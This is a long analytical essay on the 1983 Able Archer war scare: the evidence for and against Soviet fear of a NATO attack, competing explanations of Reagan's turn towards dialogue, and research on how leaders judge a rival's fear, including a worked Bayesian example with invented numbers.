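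The Archive has another explanation for the Politburo's silence. Andropov was gravely ill and governed from his hospital bed, where he summoned ministers and generals, so the important conversations would have left no minutes. Miles answers that Andropov's security staff recalled no emergency visits, and that Gorbachev, a Politburo member close to Andropov, never heard of the matter. He also notes that the Politburo held an emergency meeting without Andropov on 2 September, the day after the airliner was shot down. This is his best point, because the same men would surely have met over a suspected nuclear attack, though perhaps not over a precautionary alert.

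Some Soviet commanders were therefore worried enough to prepare for a small chance that the exercise was a trick. The evidence that anyone in the top leadership believed it was one is poor. It consists mainly of a telegram nobody can find and the later recollections of spies.

### Readiness to preempt

Soviet planning included preemption. Moscow told its stations that RYaN would lengthen the "period of anticipation" before the Soviet Union had to take "retaliatory measures". Fischer and the Archive both think this meant striking first, since a country that intends only to retaliate can wait for the enemy's launch. But such a country could also use the extra time to hide its leaders and disperse its forces. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that in the Soviet exercise Zapad in 1983, the military practised responding to reliable news of a coming attack with what he called a preemptive strike.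 But according to Vitalii Tsygichko, a General Staff analyst, the standing nuclear plan called for launching Soviet silo missiles once an attack was under way.

Nobody has shown that Soviet leaders came close to using any such plan in November 1983. Even the Archive, which argues most strongly that the scare was real, concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Yesin said that his forces "didn't have to get close to the launch". According to Miles, a preemptive strike also required the Politburo's involvement, and there is no evidence of that. He adds that when the warning satellites reported American missiles in September, the General Staff at once accepted Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false, which officers who expected an attack would have disputed.

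In Torigian's view, that false alarm was a better test of nuclear stability than Able Archer. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how powerful a "match" the exercise was. Soviet observers had watched NATO hold similar exercises every year, so Able Archer may have been a weak match, and its harmless end does not show what a stronger match would have done.

Michael Dobbs, a former Moscow correspondent for the Washington Post, takes the more frightening view in *The Six Minute War* (2026). According to Lewis, Dobbs tells the story chronologically, briefly dismisses those who call the crisis a myth, and argues that war could plausibly have come only through accidental escalation, which would not have required a Soviet plan to strike first. Lewis agrees that the danger lay in panic. He compares 1983 with the autumn of 2022, when some American officials reportedly put the odds of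 Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine at fifty-fifty. Russia did not use them, and outsiders still cannot tell how close it came to doing so.

Fraise also argues, in more measured terms, that the claim that the Soviet Union was about to launch a preemptive strike lacks empirical support, but that it is too early to say the week carried no risk of escalation. Soviet field commanders had no formal authority to fire nuclear weapons, yet some may have been physically able to do so. An accident at one of the alerted bases, or a matching American alert, could have led to escalation whatever Andropov thought. Jones thinks further releases may make the episode look worse, while Barrass, who has seen much of the British material, doubts it. The KGB's and the General Staff's own assessments from November 1983 are the records most likely to settle the argument, but Moscow has kept them closed.

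## Competing explanations of Reagan's change of mind

Reagan could have acted on a mistaken belief, so his change of mind needs explaining whether or not Soviet leaders were actually afraid. Writers on the subject often conflate this change with a change in policy. By 18 November 1983, Reagan had come to believe that the Soviets feared an attack, and over the same winter his administration set out to talk to Moscow more often and more politely. One cause could have produced both changes, but it need not have, since a president can open talks with a rival he thinks is unafraid, or decide that a rival is terrified and do nothing about it.

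Reagan already believed by 18 November 1983 that Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. Anything that first reached him after that date cannot have given him the idea, though it might have revived it after his doubts in the spring of 1984.

### News of the Soviet alert

In the popular version, Reagan heard how Soviet forces had reacted to Able Archer and was shaken. The State Department's historians searched the President's Daily Briefs, the intelligence summaries he received each morning, and other files for a document that would support this, but found only the digest item of 10 November. They write that it "remains unclear" what prompted his diary remark. He might have written it "coincidentally", or after a conversation or a paper that left no trace in the files.

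Even a well-informed briefer could not have told Reagan much. According to the 1990 PFIAB report, American intelligence learned the extent of the Soviet air alert only two weeks after the exercise ended, or about 25 November. Information that units in Poland had prepared nuclear weapons arrived on 2 December. On the day of the diary entry, Reagan could have known that some Soviet aircraft in East Germany had gone on alert for a few days because of a NATO exercise. That was weak evidence that Moscow feared an attack, and the agencies attached very little significance to it.

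Four months later, intelligence officials were still unsure what to tell the cabinet. Herbert Meyer (1984), in *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council Meyer*, warned Casey on 29 March that a worldwide nuclear command-post exercise called Night Train would begin on 3 April, and that later exercises would include the live firing of a Poseidon missile. If Able Archer had scared the Soviets, he wrote, these exercises "could really frighten them". He asked whether Casey wanted to make Defence Secretary Weinberger aware that Soviet concern might be "considerably higher than generally believed". If Weinberger had not yet received a formal warning, Reagan is unlikely to have received one the previous November.

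Reagan could still have heard something about the Soviet alert informally, and his published diary has gaps. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, searched the newly published diaries for Reagan's reaction to the exercise and found a redaction at 24 November. The missing lines might concern the Soviet alert, but Reagan wrote them six days after calling the Soviets paranoid.

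### McFarlane's two accounts

McFarlane, who saw Reagan constantly as national security adviser, is the best witness both for an informal briefing and against the idea that it mattered. American intelligence officials questioned him in December 1988, and the State Department published their record. Jones interviewed him in April 2009 for the National Security Archive.

| | December 1988 | April 2009 |
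|---|---|---|
| Subject | Gordievsky's influence on Reagan | The Soviet reaction to Able Archer |
| When he and Reagan talked | On many occasions "throughout 1983 and part of 1984" | Several times during the Asia trip of 8–14 November 1983, "on Air Force One and elsewhere" |
| What they discussed | Anxieties that Moscow was conveying "through many channels" | The Soviet reaction to the exercise |
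| How Reagan took it | As either strange paranoia or a bluff, and to be ignored in both cases | It was on his mind |

In 1988 McFarlane also said that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. He called the January 1984 speech "a natural step in a long-planned shift" and said that neither Gordievsky nor the war scare had caused it.

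The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since the officials asked about a defector and Jones about an exercise. McFarlane could have talked with Reagan about Soviet nerves all year, including on the aeroplane, and still have thought that the talks changed nothing. But the 2009 account is open to doubt because McFarlane had told the PFIAB's staff in about 1989 that he did not remember hearing of Able Archer while he worked at the White House. Perhaps he had forgotten the name but remembered the alert. It is at least as likely that, after twenty-five years and much publicity, he attached the name to a more general memory of talking about Soviet fear.

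McFarlane's other statements also suggest that he played down the war scare at first and gave it more weight as it became better known. Jones's 2008 paper quotes him as saying that the exercise had a "big influence" on Reagan's later policy, and that Reagan received the core of Gordievsky's reports from the CIA and was "very moved by them". Jones took these remarks from Beth Fischer's book and a television interview, both later than 1988.

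McFarlane's earlier account deserves more trust than his later one, but not complete trust. He gave it in the last weeks of Reagan's presidency, when a story of long-planned strategy flattered both men. The January 1984 speech came ten months before the election, which is odd if Reagan was saving the turn for his second term. McFarlane's claim that Reagan meant to ignore Soviet paranoia is also hard to reconcile with the diary. In both accounts, though, McFarlane remembered talking to Reagan about Soviet fear during 1983. Those talks could explain the diary entry even if Reagan had heard nothing about the exercise.

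### Gordievsky and the British

Gordievsky's story is more dramatic than a digest item, and several writers credit him with changing Reagan's mind. In the 2008 paper, Jones quotes Reagan's reported reply to Gordievsky's news: "I don't see how they could believe that", though Reagan added that it was something to think about. Jones writes that "after some thought" Reagan's policy changed suddenly. Reagan's reply comes from a book by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, and Jones gives no date for it, so it is not evidence that the news came before the change.

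The British shared some of Gordievsky's reporting before he defected, and a report based on it may have reached Reagan before 18 November without Gordievsky's name. But British alarm about the exercise seems to date from the following spring. According to Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017), the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, had reviewed the danger by March 1984, and some British officers had noted "an unprecedented Soviet reaction". In April, Margaret Thatcher gave instructions to seek advice on approaching the Americans.

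The news about armed aircraft, the part of the story that now seems most alarming, came from American intercepts rather than from Gordievsky. Perroots, who read Gordievsky's debriefings as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in the memorandum printed by the State Department that Gordievsky "knew nothing of a military alert" during the exercise.

Gordievsky's influence on Reagan is more plausible in 1985 than in 1983. His fuller report, with documents from KGB headquarters, began to circulate in Washington under tight restrictions in October 1985. The journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd, quoted by the National Security Archive, wrote that Reagan "was said to have read" Gordievsky's reports from beginning to end, which was unusual for him. One report was fifty pages long. Brook-Shepherd's account is hearsay, but the timing makes sense because Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev in Geneva.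 If he did read the reports, they may also have influenced the passage in his memoirs about Soviet officials who feared a first strike.

Thatcher could have influenced what Reagan wrote in his diary in June 1984. They met at 10 Downing Street on 5 June, some weeks after she had told her ministers to deal with the danger of Soviet miscalculation. Nine days later, he wrote that the Soviets might be scared of the United States. The timing suggests a link, but the entry does not mention Thatcher, and in it Reagan said that Chernenko's letter supported an idea he called his own.

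### The film, the briefing and the airliner

Several explanations concern Reagan's fear of nuclear war more than his view of the Soviets. Lewis attributes whatever worry Reagan had about nuclear war to the film *The Day After*. Jones, drawing on Fischer, argues that the film and the Pentagon's briefing on the nuclear war plan "psychologically primed" Reagan for Able Archer by giving him a specific picture of what could have followed. On this view, Reagan might have dismissed the news of a Soviet alert had it come in September, but he could not do so in November.

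Reagan watched the film on 10 October, so it could have influenced him before the Able Archer exercise. Jones places the briefing in the weeks before the exercise too, citing Fischer, whose book came out ten years before Reagan's diaries. But in his diary Reagan described his briefing from Weinberger and Vessey on 18 November, a week after the exercise had ended. Unless he had an earlier briefing on the same subject, it cannot have prepared him for anything that happened during the exercise.

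The film also gave no information about whether Soviet leaders feared an American attack. It showed what Soviet missiles would do to Kansas, which would leave a viewer dreading nuclear war. Reagan's own dread predated the film. He had called for the elimination of nuclear weapons that March, and Jones notes that he believed the biblical prophecy of Armageddon might come true as a nuclear war. Lewis therefore gives the film too much credit. It may have made an old worry more vivid, and so made Reagan readier to care about Soviet fears, but someone still had to tell him about them.

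The shooting down of the Korean airliner is more relevant, because it involved Soviet officers misjudging a threat. Reagan wondered in his memoirs, in a passage Jones quotes, about a Soviet soldier "with his finger close to a nuclear push button" making an even worse mistake. Jones thinks that "in all probability" Reagan asked himself this again during Able Archer. But the passage dates from 1990. In September 1983 Reagan called the shooting "barbaric" and a crime against humanity, describing it more as a wicked act than as a mistake made out of fear.

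The shooting down of the airliner also had the immediate effect of delaying talks. Shultz told colleagues on 19 November that he had planned to meet Gromyko in Madrid in September and then in New York, with perhaps visits by Gromyko to Reagan and by Shultz to Moscow. The airliner had "derailed these plans". An event that set diplomacy back by months is hard to see as the cause of Reagan's turn towards it, unless the shock took time to affect him.

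Reagan later named the fear of accidents as a motive. When an interviewer asked him in 1990 why relations had improved, he cited Gorbachev's economic troubles and his own belief that in such a heavily armed world "one misstep could trigger a great war". That belief was a good reason to want talks and arms cuts, but it is a poor explanation of why he called the Soviets paranoid, because he could have held it whether or not they were frightened.

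### Travellers and advisers

In a memorandum of 16 November, McFarlane told Reagan that the Soviets were anxious. No other known paper addressed to Reagan before his diary entry did so. McFarlane wrote the memorandum to prepare him for a meeting with Shultz that afternoon about channels to Moscow, a subject he called "extremely complex, important and timely". Reagan wrote his diary remark about Soviet paranoia two days later, after talking with Shultz again about the plan for these channels.

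The memorandum has the right intended reader, subject and date, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation. First, there is no proof that Reagan read it, though he may have heard its contents from McFarlane or Shultz at the meeting. Second, the anxiety the travellers noticed could have been about the new missiles, the economy or Andropov's health. Reagan would have had to infer the fear of attack himself, or learn of it from the travellers' more detailed accounts.

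The CIA paper of 30 December 1983, which the National Security Archive published, includes one visitor's report of a new "emotionalism, and a paranoia". "Paranoia" is close to Reagan's own word. The paper came six weeks too late to have influenced him, but such impressions were probably already circulating in Washington by mid-November. To judge by Brook-Shepherd's remark, Reagan had little patience for long intelligence papers, so a returning traveller's easily remembered story about frightened Russians would have suited him.

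The dates of Matlock's contacts suggest that some such reports may have come too late to explain Reagan's change of mind. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014) lists the record of an 11 October White House conversation on relations with Moscow and a 13 December memorandum in which Matlock passed on the views of an American academic. The much-quoted line that Soviet officials were "literally obsessed by fear of war" apparently comes from the academic. If so, it reached McFarlane almost a month after Reagan wrote his diary entry.

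The advisers who most wanted talks did not share Reagan's belief, or at least not in the same form. Shultz wrote in his memoirs that it had seemed "incredible, at least to us" that the Soviets would expect a genuine American attack. Matlock told McFarlane in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about an immediate clash. Both men argued for dialogue on other grounds, so they could have persuaded Reagan to talk to the Soviets without convincing him that Soviet leaders were afraid. When he wrote "I feel" in November and "my idea" in June, he may have been right to present the belief as his own. He seems to have combined the travellers' reports with his own sense of people and reached a conclusion that his experts thought too strong.

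### A turn already under way

The policy is much better documented than the belief. At 7:30 a.m. on 19 November, the day after the diary entry, twelve officials met for breakfast in Shultz's dining room at the State Department, including Bush, Shultz, McFarlane, Gates and Edwin Meese, the president's counsellor. The record is in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes* (November–December 1983), from the files of Matlock, who was to keep the only copy of the group's papers. Shultz explained that Reagan had ordered the group on 16 November to review relations with the Soviet Union in complete confidentiality. Reagan gave that order two days before he wrote about Soviet paranoia, and on the same day as McFarlane's memorandum.

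Shultz then described a policy under way since the spring. He had been meeting Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, while Hartman saw Gromyko in Moscow. Reagan had once talked to Dobrynin for two hours and raised the case of a group of Pentecostal Christians, whom the Soviets later released. The two governments had agreed on grain sales and begun negotiating about consulates and exchanges. The administration had been moving towards dialogue until a Soviet pilot shot down the airliner, and in November it was resuming that effort.

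Nobody in the recorded discussion mentioned Able Archer, the Soviet alert or a Soviet fear of attack. The officials gave other reasons for acting:

- McFarlane said that three years of work on defence, the economy and the alliance had put the United States "in a position of strength".
- Bush said that the public thought Washington was not communicating with Moscow, and that this made people uneasy.
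- Meese pointed out that critics accused Reagan of excessive rhetoric and doubted that he was serious about negotiating.
- Gates thought the prospects for the next twelve months were dismal, and wanted to use the time to lay "building blocks for the second term".

Gates's remark fits the two-term plan McFarlane recalled in 1988, and is better evidence for it than McFarlane's memory. It also helps explain the January speech, which could have been preparation for serious negotiations in 1985.

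Eagleburger came closest to Reagan's thinking. He compared the dialogue with Moscow to ships passing in the night and suggested new studies of how the world looked from each capital. At the end of the meeting he warned that the Soviets could be dangerous when in trouble and unsure of their leaders, and that Washington should "reduce the potential for miscalculation". He was worried about a weak and unpredictable government, which is related to but different from worrying about a frightened one. McFarlane, more mildly, described the Soviets as "uncertain regarding our global intentions".

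One of the papers on the breakfast table set out a "suggested policy framework" under the headings of realism, strength and negotiation. Reagan announced almost the same principles in his televised speech in January, with dialogue in place of negotiation. Shultz also told the group that work on a speech had already been done. The main lines of the January speech, which Fischer treats as the turning point, therefore existed within a day of the diary entry, and officials had probably begun work on them earlier.

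The same paper lists three aims that the administration should leave out of its explicit policy: challenging the legitimacy of the Soviet system, military superiority, and forcing the system to collapse. It calls these aims desirable but says the government must approach them "in indirect ways". The paper would have confirmed a Soviet official's fears of American superiority if he had obtained it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sudden understanding of Soviet fear drove the policy.

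The notes may not show Reagan's own reasons, because he was not at the breakfast and officials explaining a new policy to each other tend to give reasons that colleagues will accept. He could have ordered the group because he thought the Soviets were frightened, and left his staff to find more respectable arguments. Shultz's conversation with Dobrynin on 18 November offers a small test of this. He told the ambassador that the Americans were willing to hold a "totally private dialogue", and he raised arms control, the Middle East, a broken deal over a Jewish dissident and ways of helping airliners to navigate near Soviet airspace. According to his summary the next morning, he did not assure Dobrynin that nobody in Washington intended to attack, though Reagan wrote on the 18th that someone ought to tell the Soviets this. Shultz may have seen Dobrynin before he saw Reagan, but he also did not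 tell the officials at the breakfast that the president wanted such a message sent.

### Reversal or continuity

Historians who see a reversal point out that Reagan gave his conciliatory speech more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, so he cannot have been responding to Gorbachev's reforms. Fischer argues that the cause must lie in what Reagan had come to fear, and looks for it in the events of autumn 1983: the airliner, the film, the war-plan briefing and finally the exercise. Jones makes the same case in his 2008 paper and concludes that Reagan understood the danger and "corrected American policy".

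The timing rules out Gorbachev as the cause, but it does not show that anything dramatic happened in the autumn. Reagan could have changed course before Gorbachev took power because he had been planning to since January 1983, when he signed the directive that set out an agenda for talks. Fischer wrote before historians could read the diaries or the State Department's volume, so she had to rely heavily on what officials said afterwards. Of the events she stresses, only the film clearly came early enough and mattered to Reagan at the time, and it had nothing to do with Soviet fear.

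Jonathan DiCicco, a political scientist, offered a more psychological version in his 2011 article "Fear, Loathing, and Cracks in Reagan's Mirror Images". Psychologists speak of a mirror image when each of two rivals sees itself as peaceful and the other as aggressive. Each then assumes the other is lying when it claims to be afraid, because it believes a country as peaceful as itself gives no cause for fear. The image is hard to correct, since even a sincere complaint looks like more evidence of bad faith. DiCicco's title presents Able Archer as the occasion for cracks in Reagan's version of this image, and for an American first step towards better relations.

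This explanation fits Reagan's diary better than a complete reversal does, because it allows for a partial change in his views. He came to accept that the Soviet fear might be sincere, which the mirror image ruled out, but he never stopped believing that the United States was harmless. However, no document links this change to the exercise, and a few travellers' accounts could have had the same effect.

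Matlock and Simon Miles, by contrast, see much more continuity. The breakfast notes support Matlock's insistence that Reagan had wanted negotiations from the start, and they date from long before anyone had a reputation to protect on this question. Miles argues in *Engaging the Evil Empire* that Reagan and Andropov both wanted a better relationship, and that quiet contacts did much to keep the crises of the early 1980s from turning into war. According to Torigian's summary, Miles already finds signs of the end of the Cold War in those years.

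James Graham Wilson's *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014) is harder to classify. Miles lists it among the works that treat the exercise as a near miss, but Wilson mainly argues that the Cold War ended through individuals adapting to events rather than through a grand strategy. He agrees with Matlock that Reagan's engagement mattered but disagrees with McFarlane's 1988 view of how far anyone had planned it. The record of 1983 fits Wilson's argument fairly well. Reagan's government had a direction and a written agenda, lost several months to the airliner crisis, then hurriedly put together a speech and a secret committee.

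The continuity school has the stronger case on policy. Even if Reagan's view of Soviet fear had not changed, his government would probably still have formed the group and written much the same speech. But continuity does not explain his belief that Soviet leaders feared an attack, which appears in none of the plans and which his main advisers doubted. If that belief had any effect, it was on what he hoped to get from a summit. By June 1984 he wanted to use one to find out whether the Soviets were afraid, a purpose that no known planning paper had suggested to him.

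### Acting on a near miss that may not have happened

Miles argues that the Able Archer exercise did not bring the world close to war, but that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare was one of the things that led him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. Torigian highlights this argument and infers from it that what actually happens in a crisis is often "beside the point" for its long-term effect on leaders. He suggests that Able Archer may have mattered most for this long-term effect.

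He also cites Richard Nixon, who wrongly believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, and Nikita Khrushchev, who wrongly believed that his own had settled the Suez crisis of 1956. Both men concluded that such threats work. If Reagan was mistaken, he drew a safer lesson. A false belief about a past crisis can evidently push a leader towards either threats or talks, depending on the lesson he draws from it.

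The argument is sound in general, but it goes too far in Reagan's case. In November 1983 he recorded that the Soviets were afraid, but he did not mention that a war had just been narrowly avoided, and Lewis points out that Americans grew alarmed about the exercise only later. Torigian's claim that some officials thought at the time that they had survived a near miss may be true of a few people who saw the intercepts, such as Perroots, though even he became fully alarmed only after the report of 2 December. The documents support only the claim that Reagan believed the Soviets were afraid and wanted to calm them, though their fear may have been weaker or more general than he supposed.

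If Moscow was exaggerating its fear, as the CIA's analysts thought, its campaign misled Reagan, who took the fear to be sincere. But he still deployed the missiles, which limits how much Moscow could have gained by deceiving him.

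## Studies of how people revise their beliefs about a rival's fear

By June 1984 Reagan took Soviet fear more seriously than most of his experts did. Political scientists and psychologists have studied why people rarely notice the fear they cause, and why two people with the same evidence can judge a rival differently. Most of this research concerns a rival's intentions or willingness to fight rather than its fear, so it applies to Reagan mainly by analogy.

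### Why leaders overlook the fear they cause

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation of why leaders overlook a rival's fear. Leaders who have no plans to attack assume that the rival knows this. If the rival then builds missiles or complains of danger, they think it has nothing to fear, so they conclude that it must be aggressive or bluffing and build more weapons of their own. The rival's leaders see the weapons but cannot know why they were built. Each side becomes more certain of the other's hostility, even if neither wanted a fight.

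Jervis later quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows the habit. British officers were considering railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They expected a British line to give Britain "a considerable defensive advantage" and a Russian line to give Russia "a considerable offensive advantage". The officers were presumably not trying to deceive anyone, since they were writing for their own side.

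Jervis thought that fear explained only some rivalries. In others, the rival wants to expand and treats each concession as a sign of weakness. The two cases call for nearly opposite policies. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is a harder problem. A threat that would restrain a greedy state may make an insecure one more dangerous. Leaders therefore need to know which kind of rival they face, and Jervis's argument implies that peaceful leaders will tend to mistake fear for greed.

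"Correspondence bias" adds to the problem. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of psychological research for the US Army War College, reports that when someone's motives are unclear, American observers tend to attribute the person's behaviour to fixed traits, such as a suspicious character, and neglect the person's circumstances, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. When Reagan called the Soviets "paranoid" in November 1983, he was explaining their behaviour by a trait.

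Both sides usually make this error. According to Abbe, the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke some Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar to our view of them". He warned that such pictures could become self-fulfilling.

Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, scholars of international relations in Britain, call the ability to escape this trap "security dilemma sensibility" in work that includes *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008). A leader who has it can see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions may have helped cause that fear. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, an essay on the Duck of Minerva website, turns this idea into a question for officials to ask whenever a rival does something they dislike: "To what extent are they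 responding to what we are doing?"

By this standard, Reagan had half of the ability in November 1983 and came closer to the other half in June 1984. A leader can have this ability without thinking the rival harmless, and Reagan never thought the Soviet Union harmless in these years.

### A worked example

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. With the belief expressed as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

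odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an official initially sees a 20 per cent chance that Soviet fear is real and an 80 per cent chance that it is a scheme to frighten Western voters, or odds of 1 to 4. Out of a hundred governments in Moscow's position, 20 would be frightened and 80 would be scheming. The official then asks how many of each kind would produce the evidence at hand.

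| Evidence | Frightened governments that would produce it (of 20) | Scheming governments that would produce it (of 80) | Belief that the fear is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaints about the danger of war | 18 | 72 | 18 in 90, or 20% |
| Private reports of fear | 12 | 24 | 12 in 36, or 33% |
| A secret alert, if alerts of this kind are unusual | 16 | 16 | 16 in 32, or 50% |
| The same alert, if it is nearly routine | 13 | 40 | 13 in 53, or about 25% |

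Public complaints should not change an official's belief that the fear is real, because a frightened government and a scheming one are equally likely to make them (a likelihood ratio of 1). An official who starts at 20 per cent should stay there even after reading a thousand *Pravda* editorials about American warmongers. Private reports are twice as likely if the fear is real, so they raise the belief to 33 per cent.

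The secret alert matters most, and reasonable people can differ most about it. An official who thinks the alert was four times as likely if the Soviet government was frightened than if it was not raises the probability of fear from 20 per cent to 50. An analyst who thinks that Soviet air units often do something similar during NATO exercises might use a ratio of only 1.3, which would raise it to about 25 per cent. Both have applied the rule correctly, but they disagree about a question of fact, namely how the Soviet air force normally behaves. They could have resolved much of the disagreement by comparing the alert with the Soviet response to each earlier Able Archer.

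The gap widens as evidence accumulates. An official who accepts both the private reports and the alert at full value multiplies the odds by 2 and then by 4, reaching 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The analysts of May 1984 suspected that the private reports came from people repeating official propaganda they had absorbed. On that view, the reports have a ratio of about 1, and the belief stays near 25 per cent. A president and his analysts could start with the same opinion, see the same evidence and reason correctly, yet differ by about 40 percentage points.

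Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If five travellers each came home with a story of frightened Russians, counting the stories separately would raise an official's estimate from 20 per cent to 89 per cent. But if all five had dined with the same handful of Moscow officials, their stories would amount to little more than one report. A president who hears such stories one at a time over several weeks could easily treat them as five independent reports.

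Reagan had probably heard the travellers' reports by 18 November, but little or nothing about the alert. In the example, that would justify a belief of 33 per cent, yet he wrote as if he had no doubt. If his memoir is right that he had once thought such a fear almost impossible, his apparent certainty is even harder to explain, because someone who starts at 5 per cent and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 reaches only about 10 per cent. He may have given the reports much more weight than the example does, or heard more than the surviving papers show. It is also quite possible that he was never as sure of the opposite as he later remembered.

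The rule also implies an extreme version of Jervis's argument. A leader who assigns zero probability to the rival being afraid will never come to believe it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Such a leader will explain each new sign of fear as better acting.

### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge intentions

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines what evidence officials attend to when they assess an adversary. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. The article covers three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, the Reagan administration's view of it from 1985 to 1988, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939. For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked whether officials' judgments changed when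 a given theory predicted they would, and whether officials cited the evidence that should matter under that theory.

Two of the theories assume that observers are fairly rational. In one, they watch for actions that require a real sacrifice or commitment, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, and ignore talk that requires neither. In the other, they judge a rival's intentions from the size and growth of its armed forces. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third, the "selective attention thesis". It predicts that leaders will rely on vivid personal impressions and on whatever they consider telling in light of their own theories, while intelligence agencies will rely on what they are organised to count, mostly weapons.

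In the Carter case, three colleagues read the same event differently. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in early 1978, Brzezinski saw the intervention as part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking an opportunity, and Carter wavered between the two views. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind but not Vance's, who still called it largely an expedient reaction. Yarhi-Milo attributes part of Carter's change to a loss of trust in Brezhnev. Carter believed they had reached a frank understanding at their summit in Vienna that June, and he took Brezhnev's excuse that the Afghan government had asked for the troops as an insult to his intelligence. The intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about Soviet aims, but they all explained their judgments by the Soviet military build-up, which none of the three men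 did.

Reagan's case begins two years after Able Archer. Yarhi-Milo finds that he continued to see Soviet intentions as expansionist until the middle of 1987. He changed his mind over the next year, after Gorbachev accepted American terms on medium-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. These were costly actions, as the first theory requires. But Reagan also gave great weight to gestures that demanded little of Gorbachev. Reagan had given the Soviets lists of people who wanted to leave the country, and was impressed when some of them began to get exit permits. He repeatedly attributed his new opinion to what he had seen of Gorbachev in private at four summits.

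Weinberger was unpersuaded, writing in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". The intelligence agencies treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics and revised their estimates of Soviet aims only in mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds.

In November 1983 Reagan wrote that the Soviets were afraid, but for more than three years afterwards he still believed that they were bent on expansion. A leader can evidently recognise a rival's fear long before trusting its intentions, which may explain why Reagan offered talks in 1984 but kept the missiles. He often said that nations "are armed because they mistrust each other", and not the other way round. Someone who believes this will try to reduce the mistrust first and expect arms cuts to follow.

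Yarhi-Milo's pattern only partly fits the earlier disagreement between Reagan and his analysts. The analysts argued largely from military evidence, above all the lack of a general mobilisation, but they also cited Soviet caution at sea and in diplomacy, a kind of evidence the agencies in the three cases seldom used. Reagan had not yet met a Soviet leader as president, so he lacked the kind of evidence that later moved him most. The closest he had was other people's stories about Moscow, which were second-hand but far more vivid than a table of aircraft readiness.

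Vivid evidence can also mislead. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and came away with the impression that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Some of his cabinet colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain gave up his view only after German troops entered Prague the following March, and he seems to have felt the broken promise as a personal humiliation. Reagan judged Gorbachev in much the same way, by personal impression. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not ask which observers were right, so the study does not show that a leader's instinct is more reliable than an agency's count.

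The selective attention thesis is also hard to refute. If leaders notice whatever is relevant to their own theories, almost any pattern of attention will fit, and Yarhi-Milo concedes that this part of the thesis cannot be used to predict when someone's judgment will change. The evidence from the Reagan years comes partly from public statements and memoirs, and a president who calls the Soviet leader a friend is conducting diplomacy as well as describing an impression. The prediction about agencies is firmer because it could easily have failed, and the estimates in all three cases mostly match it.

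The agencies may also have been slow because they reached their judgments in groups. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which individuals and small groups judged how determined an adversary was and then received new information. The groups started with higher estimates and revised them less. The experiment was about resolve, not fear, but it offers an innocent explanation of why an estimate that several agencies agreed on in May 1984 reappeared almost word for word in August.

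### What happens when people take the rival's side

Scholars of international relations have for decades recommended that leaders imagine the situation from a rival's side, so that they notice the fear they cause. These scholars usually cite historical cases in which someone failed to do this, but experiments testing the advice have produced much less encouraging results.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments with the public in the United States and China. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), they report that respondents in both countries showed the kind of thinking Jervis described, and that Chinese respondents showed more of it. Taking the rival's perspective often shifted people's policy preferences towards escalation and away from cooperation. According to the summary on the *Faculty members* page of the University of Hong Kong,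 where Quek teaches, the exercise can backfire when people perceive a threat to their own identity and goals.

Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, adds that two people who had both tried to see the same action from the adversary's side could have opposite responses, one escalatory and the other conciliatory, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. People inclined to take others' perspectives without prompting generally reacted the same way as people whom the researchers had asked to do so.

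Even an honest attempt to see a situation through a rival's eyes can backfire, because it draws on what a person already believes about the rival and adds no new information. Suppose an American who believes that Beijing wants to drive the United States out of Asia tries to see a Chinese naval patrol from Beijing's perspective. This person will imagine planners with that goal, and may then want a stronger response than before. Another American, who believes that Beijing feels surrounded, will imagine anxious planners and may want to keep American ships further away.

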